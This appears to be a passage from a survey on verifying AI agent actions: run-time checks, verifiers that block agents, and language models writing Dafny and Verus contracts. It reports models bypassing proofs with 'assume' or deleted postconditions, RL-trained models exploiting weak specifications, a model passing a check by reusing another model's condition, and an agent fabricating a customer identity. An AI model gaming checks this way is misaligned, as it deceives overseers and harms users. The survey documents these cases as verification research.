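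In a separate comparison at the medium fault level, agents that checked but never retried completed about 80% of tasks, against 72% for agents that checked and then retried when necessary. They duplicated actions in 20% of runs, against 28%. With so few runs, the difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that most of the benefit comes from the check.

A postcondition that is good enough for a proof may be useless for checking whether an action has already happened. If a withdrawal of 60 from a balance of 150 times out, b ≥ 0 is true whether or not the money has left the account. The exact postcondition, b = B − 60, distinguishes the two cases only if nobody else uses the account. If the withdrawal went through but someone also deposited 50, the balance is 140 instead of the expected 90, the test returns false, and the agent withdraws another 60. It is safer to look for this particular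 withdrawal in the account's transaction history.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the idempotency key from the agent, the type of action, its contents and the time, rounded to an interval. If two deliberate withdrawals of 60 fell in the same interval and the requests were otherwise identical, they would get the same key and the bank would ignore the second. Including a step number in each request would prevent this.

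### False assumptions about the workspace

People have to write the conditions that these systems test, but for agents that write software, a program can infer many of the conditions from the proposed action. For instance, the command "python reproduce.py" requires a file called reproduce.py in the current folder.

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs of a coding agent and found that 7.9% of its tool calls relied on a false assumption of this kind. Most involved missing files or undefined Python names. When the agent recovered from such an error, it typically needed three more steps.

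The tool StateMirror extracts the assumptions from each call and tests them against the actual workspace without running the call. On 2,508 labeled actions, it caught 1,011 of the 1,401 that relied on a false assumption (72%) and raised 64 false alarms on the other 1,107. The median check took 1.5 milliseconds. The best of three language models asked to judge the same actions did considerably worse and took many seconds per action.

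Many of the false alarms involved a missing file that the call itself or an earlier step would create. When a call creates a file and then reads it, the file has to exist between the creation and the read. StateMirror incorrectly treats this intermediate assertion as a precondition of the whole call.

If StateMirror can't determine whether an assumption is true, it lets the call proceed. This suits its purpose, because a command that refers to a missing file usually just produces an error message. A tool that checks payments or deletions should instead block the call when it can't determine this.

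In a controlled test, the agents repaired 95 of 100 faulty calls after being warned. On 79 tasks where StateMirror had found a problem, blocking the faulty calls reduced the agent's time by 15.8%. The agent solved 48 tasks with or without blocking, so the checks saved effort on mistakes it could have recovered from anyway.

### Failures that a check finds too late

Suppose an agent has to cancel a customer's insurance policy and then buy a new one. Canceling requires an existing policy, and the new insurer accepts only customers under 65. If the customer is 67, the first check passes, the agent cancels the old policy, and the second check fails, leaving the customer with no insurance.

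Working backward through both steps would have revealed the problem at the start. Canceling a policy doesn't change anyone's age, so the customer must be under 65 before the cancellation. A check that considers only the next action, like ToolGate's, doesn't test for this requirement. Keeping the system in recoverable states would also prevent the dead end, but somebody must work out in advance which states those are.

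If an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person, testing the postcondition can only reveal the mistake after the file has been sent. For irreversible actions like this, all the protection has to come from checking the precondition.

A check is also limited to what the verifier can observe. ToolGate's symbolic state, for example, contains what earlier tools returned. If a tool read a balance of 150 an hour ago and another program has since withdrawn 100, the precondition b ≥ 60 still holds in the symbolic state, although the actual balance is now 50.

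Reading the balance again just before the withdrawal makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Unless a proof has already shown that nothing can interfere, the bank has to test the balance and withdraw the money in one indivisible action. Alternatively, the agent can send the version number of the account record it read, and the bank can refuse the request if the number has changed.

### Agents that fail after a block

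An agent whose unsafe action is refused can complete the task only if it finds another way. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated airline and retail customers. The agents had to follow written rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking.

The study compared agents that acted directly with agents whose proposals first went to a verifier, which was the same language model with different instructions. The agent could revise a rejected proposal, but after three rejections in a row, the system carried out the last proposal anyway. The study covered 2,970 runs with two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, which have about 20 billion and 9 billion parameters.

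Even in the best setting, only 5.3% of runs completed the task without breaking a rule, and in several settings none did. Sah and colleagues report that agents rarely recovered from a block. Success rates after a block ranged from 21% for the larger model in simpler tasks to almost 0% in retail, although one retail figure rests on only three cases. With verification, the models also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

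The low recovery rates partly reflect weak agents. In the runs with a verifier, success depended on what went wrong:

| Event during the run | Task completed |
|---|---|
| no rejection and no tool error | 21.3% |
| at least one rejection | 18.7% |
| at least one tool error | 13.1% |
| both | 7.7% |

These agents failed nearly four times out of five even when nothing blocked them, and a rejection alone is associated with a drop of only 2.6 percentage points. A stronger agent might recover far more often, so the study is weak evidence of how today's best models respond to a refusal.

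The verifier was unreliable too. Sah and colleagues report that it intercepted 94% of the larger model's rule-breaking proposals in retail. Yet their success rates imply that nearly 290 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier completed the task while breaking a rule. The system forced an action through after three rejections in only 28 runs, and just one of those completed its task. So in almost all of those 290 or so runs, the verifier must have approved an action that broke a rule.

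Many of these violations involved made-up identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer didn't want to share personal details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. The lookup succeeded and gave the agent access to an account. Sah and colleagues propose requiring that every identifier come from an earlier tool result. An ordinary program that records those results can check this precondition without a language model's judgment.

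### What watching can confirm

Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can certify every safe program in advance. The theorem concerns programs in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on their running time. Suppose a program is safe if it never performs a certain forbidden action. A gatekeeper can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until the action occurs. But no checkable set of rules provides a certificate for every safe program and for no unsafe ones.

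The reason is the halting problem. For any computation, we can write a program that carries it out and then performs the forbidden action. The program is safe exactly when the computation never ends. If a rulebook certified all the safe programs and no others, we could use it to confirm every case in which a computation runs forever, which is impossible.

Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that a given rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program, no such certificate can exist, so the program searches forever and never performs the forbidden action.

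We can still prove particular sequences safe. The theorem implies that every rulebook misses some safe programs, but not that two withdrawals from 150 are among them, and their proof takes only a few lines. A gatekeeper can even add the program from the previous paragraph to its rulebook, since we have just shown that it is safe, but the larger rulebook will still miss some other safe program.

In practice, a gatekeeper needs a checkable set of programs that includes every program it must admit and no unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle lists proof-carrying code as one way to get such a set, although a safe program without a proof cannot be admitted until someone supplies a proof or rewrites the program.

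Difficult programs also seem to be rare unless somebody designs them. In a test on 2.2 million random programs, excluding those whose status the method couldn't settle, only 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones. But an adversary can easily delay a violation beyond any fixed number of steps.

If a program may run for at most T steps, a gatekeeper can check whether it breaks the rule by running it in a sandbox for T steps. Pérez-Acle shows that, on some programs, any checker that is always right must do nearly as much work as running them. Reading the code can be faster only if the checker sometimes makes a mistake or declines to answer.

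Monitoring a program as it runs is also less useful for other kinds of rules. If a program must eventually answer every request, no finite run can confirm that it complies. Nor can a finite run confirm a violation, because a missing answer may still come. A finite run also can't confirm whether a program obeys a rule that its published output must never depend on a secret.

### Choosing between advance proof and run-time checks

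The choice depends mainly on the cost of stopping halfway and on what the verifier can know at each moment.

| Situation | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| the actions only read data or are easy to undo | run-time checks | a failed check costs little more than time |
| the plan is fixed and includes an irreversible step | advance proof for everything that must follow that step | a later failed check would leave the plan half finished |
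| the agent chooses each action after seeing the last result | an invariant proved in advance, and a run-time check that each action preserves it | the full sequence isn't known at the start |
| the verifier can't read the relevant state | advance proof from contracts | there is nothing to test at run time |
| other processes may change the state | both, with the final test inside the action itself | a proof may rest on a false assumption about them, and a separate reading can go out of date |
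| nobody knows whether a tool keeps to its contract | run-time postcondition tests, starting with harmless actions | a proof would rely on an unsupported contract |

When a verifier both proves a sequence safe in advance and checks the state before each action, a failed check shows that one of the proof's assumptions is false. Suppose it has proved from the exact contract that two withdrawals are safe from any balance of at least 120, and it reads the balance before each one. If the account starts at 150 and the second reading is 40, that reading contradicts the proof. The bank may have charged a fee that the contract omits, or another process may have withdrawn money. The verifier should then refuse the withdrawal and stop relying on that contract until somebody finds the cause.

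## Using language models to write the conditions between steps

Proving a program correct in advance and checking it at run time both require someone to write conditions. This takes so much effort that verification has mostly been limited to small or critical programs. Language models can now do much of this work. A model reads the program and proposes contracts, loop invariants and other assertions, which a verifier such as Dafny tries to prove. If the proof fails, the model reads the error message and tries again.

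The model doesn't need to be reliable, because a wrong guess only creates an implication that the verifier can't prove. This wastes time but can't lead to a false theorem.

This is true only if the model can't change what must be proved or avoid proving it. Dafny's "assume" command makes the verifier accept a statement without proof, and a model could also delete a postcondition that it can't prove. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) guards against both. The system checks that every original precondition and postcondition is still in the file and rejects any command that bypasses a proof. After Dafny has checked the file, a second language model checks for subtler workarounds, such as redefining a term in the contract so that it is always true.

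### Restoring assertions within a given program

Models are already good at writing these conditions when the contracts are fixed. The usual test is DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs that Loughridge and colleagues published in 2024. It removes the assertions and loop invariants from verified programs and keeps the code and contracts. The model has to restore enough assertions and invariants for Dafny to verify the program again.

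The best score in the original study was 68%. *DafnyPro* (2026) reported 86.2% in January, and AxDafny reached 92.7% in June using Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Much of the improvement comes from the verifier's feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone verified 68.5% of the programs in a single attempt, about the same as the 2024 result. With error messages and up to 20 attempts, it verified 92.7%, and most of the gain came in the first five rounds. The scores are not perfectly comparable. *DafnyPro* reports that 70 of the 782 starting programs did not compile until its developers fixed them, and that cheating had inflated some earlier results. About ten points of DafnyPro's score come from a library of hand-selected proof hints, which AxDafny does not use.

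### DafnyCOMP: writing contracts that join

In DafnyBench, people have already settled what each function assumes and guarantees. DafnyCOMP, the benchmark that Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, requires the model to write these contracts. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had described how they built the first 300 programs in a preprint with the same title:

1. They collected 1,847 Python functions from a dataset of programming exercises. Each has one input, one output and fairly complicated branches or loops.
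2. They chained two to five functions together, so that each function's output is the next one's input. After type checks and tests, 1,200 programs remained.
3. The model Claude Sonnet 4 translated the programs into Dafny piece by piece, with up to ten rounds of repair. Dafny verified 564 of them, and the researchers kept 300.

The benchmark then removes every function's contract, including the preconditions and postconditions, the lists of what the function may read or change, and the quantities that show it terminates. The code stays, and the model must write new contracts that let Dafny verify the whole program.

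The final version, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, has 400 programs. In 300 of them the functions form a chain, and in the other 100 they call each other in branching patterns. The best model verified 2% of the chains within eight attempts, and most models verified less than 1%. On earlier benchmarks with single functions, the success rate was over 58%.

One slightly weak postcondition can break a chain. In an example from the preprint, the function digitSum adds up the digits of a number. The model's contract for it omits the postcondition result ≥ 0, but the next function requires an input of at least 0. The code is correct and never returns a negative sum, but the contract allows a result of −3, so the join fails. If the next function's guarantee depends on that input, the later joins are in doubt too, which Xu and colleagues call a domino effect.

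Longer programs would be harder to verify even if combining functions added no difficulty of its own. The chains average 3.2 functions, so a model that got each function right 58% of the time, independently, would verify about 17% of programs of that length. The actual rate of 2% is much lower, but composition may not explain the whole difference. DafnyCOMP's functions are also more complicated than DafnyBench's, with a median of seven loop invariants and four assertions per program.

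The preprint has different figures, which apply only to that version. Its best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, verified 7% of the programs within eight attempts. It also gives an average of 3.69% for its 13 models, although the scores in its own results table average about 1.3%. From 900 failed attempts, it reports these causes:

| Cause of failure in the 2025 preprint | Share |
|---|---|
| a contract doesn't carry a needed fact to another function | 39.2% |
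| the annotations contradict the code | 21.7% |
| an argument by induction breaks down, for example because a step doesn't preserve an invariant | 14.1% |
| other causes, such as syntax errors and timeouts | 25.0% |

The preprint attributes the low scores to a fundamental limit of current model architectures. All the tested models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems have done much better on related tasks.

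### Chains of functions with newer models

*CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of models from the second half of 2026. It uses functions in Rust, a programming language for which the verifier Verus can check proofs. A program links functions whenever one's output has a suitable type for another's input. It then removes their postconditions, loop invariants and other proof annotations, which the model has to restore.

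GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94% of the tasks with one function but 35% of those with three. Kimi K3's score fell from 87.9% to 57.9%, and no model solved a chain of ten. If failures on single functions were independent, the expected scores for three functions would be about 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 68% for Kimi K3. Composition therefore seems to lower GPT-5.6 Sol's score much more than Kimi K3's.

These scores can't be compared directly with the 2% on DafnyCOMP. In CodeWalk, the program that calls the functions contains an assertion about what each result must satisfy, so the model can see what the missing postcondition has to imply. But the model must also restore the loop invariants.

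Models do better still when they can renegotiate contracts. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, assign an AI agent to each function of a C program. The agent writes that function's contract, and no other agent may change it. It starts by assuming contracts for the functions that its own function calls, so all the agents can work at once. When a proof fails at a join, the agent has three options, which match the causes of a failed join:

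- It can ask for a stronger postcondition from the function it calls.
- It can ask for a weaker precondition.
- It can strengthen its own function's precondition, which its callers must then satisfy.

An agent grants a request only if its function's code supports the change. In one example, a main program reverses the array 1, 2, 3, and its proof depends on the result being 3, 2, 1. The reversing function's postcondition is just "true", so the main program's agent requests one that describes the reversed array. To prove the new postcondition, the reversing function's agent may in turn need a stronger specification for the function that swaps two elements.

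The largest test was a program of about 20,000 lines that reads the certificates computers use to identify each other online. It has 210 functions, with calls nested up to 16 deep. Using Claude Opus 4.5, the agents finished in under six hours. Experts had previously needed months to verify the program by hand. The verifier Frama-C proved all the checks for run-time errors, such as reading outside an array, and 90.6% of the conditions around them, including the contracts the agents had written. A proof about one function may rely on an unproved condition of another, so Lin and colleagues claim a near-complete absence of run-time errors rather than a complete one.

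The requests between agents made a large difference where calls were deeply nested, but hardly any in programs with shallow calls. On two smaller parts of the same program, with calls nested up to 8 and 10 deep, Frama-C proved 99.7% of the surrounding conditions with the requests and 81% without them.

This result is evidence against a fundamental limit, since the models are only slightly newer than those in the preprint. But the task is also easier, because the agents get feedback from the verifier and from each other, and ruling out run-time errors often requires much weaker contracts than proving that a program computes the right answer.

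### Contracts that are proved but say too little

A verifier checks whether the code satisfies the contract, but it cannot check whether the contract captures what people wanted. If a model writes the contract, it can make the proof easier by writing one that guarantees less. Even if someone else writes the contract, a weak one lets the model write code that satisfies it without doing what people wanted.

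Tan encountered the second problem in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) while training models to write Dafny programs, with a reward when Dafny accepted their code. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% during training, but many specifications were too weak, and the models had learned to exploit them instead of implementing the intended solutions. Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models respond to the verifier's errors. On the cleaned-up tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

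In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models write poor contracts by having several models write contracts and proofs for 762 Rust functions. Of the 7,081 Verus-accepted results they analyzed, only 42.3% passed all three further checks: the contract wasn't trivial, it gave the right verdict on a set of concrete inputs and outputs, and it was equivalent to a reference contract.

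Only about 1.4% of the contracts were completely empty, with a postcondition that is always true. A contract that omits one important fact is harder to notice. In one example, a function should return the shortest list from a collection. The model's contract guarantees that the result is as short as the shortest list, but not that it comes from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the contract would allow the result [9]. If the next step had to find the returned list in the collection, the contract would not guarantee that the list is there.

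The 42.3% figure probably understates what current models can do, since the study used older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. A contract can also fail the comparison without being bad. More than half of the flagged results failed only because Verus couldn't prove the two contracts equivalent. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 61 suspicious references and found likely defects in 36. Repairing one of these made it equivalent to 10 of the 11 contracts that had failed against it.

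A contract can also be wrong because the model misinterpreted the requirements. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had models translate clinical trial criteria into Dafny. When a model independently translated the same text twice, the two versions agreed only 59.3% of the time. A verifier can prove that code satisfies either version, but it can't determine which one matches the text.

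Comparing two translations of the same criteria is a useful way to detect errors, provided that the translations are independent. In Maji's experiment, one model wrote a formal condition, another wrote code for the same criteria, and Dafny checked the code against the condition. When the second model was a weaker one, it sometimes passed the check by calling the first model's condition from its code instead of translating the criteria itself.

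### Testing a contract on the next step

Trying to prove the next step from a postcondition can reveal that the postcondition is too weak. *ConVer* (2026) does this for whole C programs. Before it checks any function's code, it checks whether the program's overall goal follows from the contracts alone. If the goal doesn't follow, some contract may be too weak, even if every function satisfies its own.

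*Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) gives an example in which the contract of a function called mkdup has a precondition and a list of what the function may change, but no postcondition. Without a postcondition, the contract isn't enough to prove the calling program's property, even though mkdup satisfies the contract.

This test shows only that the contract is strong enough for the steps somebody has tried. If the next step is unknown, another test is needed.

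### Testing a contract on broken code

The other test is to break the code on purpose and see whether the verifier still accepts it. If it does, the contract doesn't rule out that error. The verifier accepts the version of withdraw that empties the account if the postcondition is b ≥ 0, but rejects it if the postcondition is the exact one, b = B − 60.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for Dafny contracts that allow more than one result. The tool makes many small changes to a function and keeps the altered versions that still satisfy the contract. Some changes don't affect the results, so the tool also runs the original and the altered version on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the altered code and the input together prove that the contract allows more than one result, and anyone with Dafny can repeat the check.

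One of their examples calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. The contract guarantees only that the answer is at least 0, so Dafny also accepts a version that always returns 0. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462. The benchmark containing this function had labeled its contract strong.

The tool can also prove that a contract allows only one result for each input. It writes a program that calls the function twice with the same input, and uses Dafny to try to prove from the contract alone that the results are equal. For withdraw, the postcondition b ≥ 0 fails this test, since two calls from a balance of 150 could leave 90 and 0. The exact postcondition passes because both calls must leave 90.

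Silva and colleagues applied these methods to 3,910 verified functions from two benchmarks, completing some certificates outside the automatic search. They found that 3,323 of the contracts, or 85%, allow more than one result. In the larger benchmark's single-function files, 70.2% of the contracts that the benchmark had labeled as strong allow more than one result.

A postcondition can allow several results and still be useful to later steps. For example, b ≥ B − 65, which leaves room for bank fees, fails the test with two calls but rejects the version that empties an account of 150. The broken versions should therefore contain errors that matter to the people who rely on the contract.

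This kind of test has exposed serious gaps in real systems. Silva and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Fonseca and others tested IronFleet, a verified system that runs across several computers. IronFleet's code carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. When the researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, the system still passed verification. In a payment system, the same gap could cause a customer to be charged twice.

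Testing postconditions against concrete wrong outputs takes less work than testing them against broken code. Wang and colleagues weakened 415 postconditions and checked whether each still rejected a prepared set of wrong outputs. This check detected 334 of the weakened versions (80%). The others were missed mostly because the set contained none of the wrong outputs that the weakening had let in.

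### FM-Agent: reasoning in plain English

Formal contracts are hard to write for a large program, especially if AI agents wrote the code and nobody knows exactly what each function should do. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) therefore describes a system that writes preconditions and postconditions in ordinary language and uses a language model to judge whether one condition implies another.

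The system first writes a contract for each function, starting with the program's entry points and working toward the functions they call. It bases each contract largely on what the callers expect, because a contract based only on the code may repeat the code's mistakes. For example, CCC, a C compiler that Anthropic built with its coding agent, has a function that decides whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, the function first rejects any word that doesn't start with one of 16 characters, which wrongly excludes the keyword "nullptr". A contract derived from the code listed the 16 characters as a requirement, while the contract derived from the callers required the function to recognize all reserved keywords.

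FM-Agent then works forward through the function. From the precondition and the first block of code, the model infers a postcondition, which becomes the precondition of the next block. At the end of each path, the model compares the last postcondition with the contract. In the example, the function reports "not a keyword" after establishing only that the word doesn't start with one of the 16 characters. This doesn't imply that the word is not a keyword, so FM-Agent reports a possible bug. Finally, it tries up to ten times to trigger the bug with a test of the whole program. In this case, a short C program containing "nullptr" triggered it.

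When a function has several callers, the basic rule is that it should accept inputs that meet any caller's precondition and guarantee every caller's postcondition. Taken literally, this is too strict, because each postcondition should apply only to inputs that meet the matching precondition. For example, one caller might pass only positive numbers to an absolute-value function and expect the same number back, while another passes only negative numbers and expects the sign to change. No function can do both for every input. Ding and colleagues present the rule as an illustration and leave the language model to combine the conditions.

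They tested FM-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four systems that AI coding agents had written:

| System | Lines of code | New bugs |
|---|---|---|
| CCC, a compiler | 143,000 | 339 |
| VibeTensor, a machine learning framework | 108,000 | 141 |
| VibeOS, an operating system | 15,000 | 23 |
| Bespoke OLAP, a database engine | 11,000 | 19 |

The developers had already tested the systems, but the 522 bugs still included crashes, memory errors and wrong results. The analysis took about two days and 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A simpler version found only 57 bugs in CCC. It derived contracts from the code alone and asked the model for a verdict without step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two changes mattered more.

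Since no prover checks the implications, a wrong guess can now hide a bug as well as waste time. If the model reports a bug that doesn't exist, the tests will usually fail to trigger it, and FM-Agent discards the report. But when the model wrongly accepts an implication, it reports no bug, so FM-Agent has nothing to test. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't sound, so a function that passes may still be wrong.

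Small error rates also compound along a chain. In a preliminary experiment, a model correctly predicted the output of short functions in 438 of 444 cases, or 98.6%. If each of 50 consecutive inferences had an independent 98.6% chance of being right, all 50 would be right only about half the time. Inferring a postcondition is harder than predicting one output, because the postcondition must hold for every input the precondition allows.

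For the compiler and the database engine, FM-Agent could compare test results with those of established programs. Where no such program exists, it compares them with the expected behavior in the contracts, which a language model wrote. A mistaken contract could therefore make the tests appear to confirm a bug in correct code.

FM-Agent can recover some of the lost certainty by translating precise conditions into formulas and giving them to an automatic prover. If the translation contains undefined terms, the system relies on the language model's judgment instead. The prover's guarantee covers only the implications it has checked, and only if the translation is faithful.
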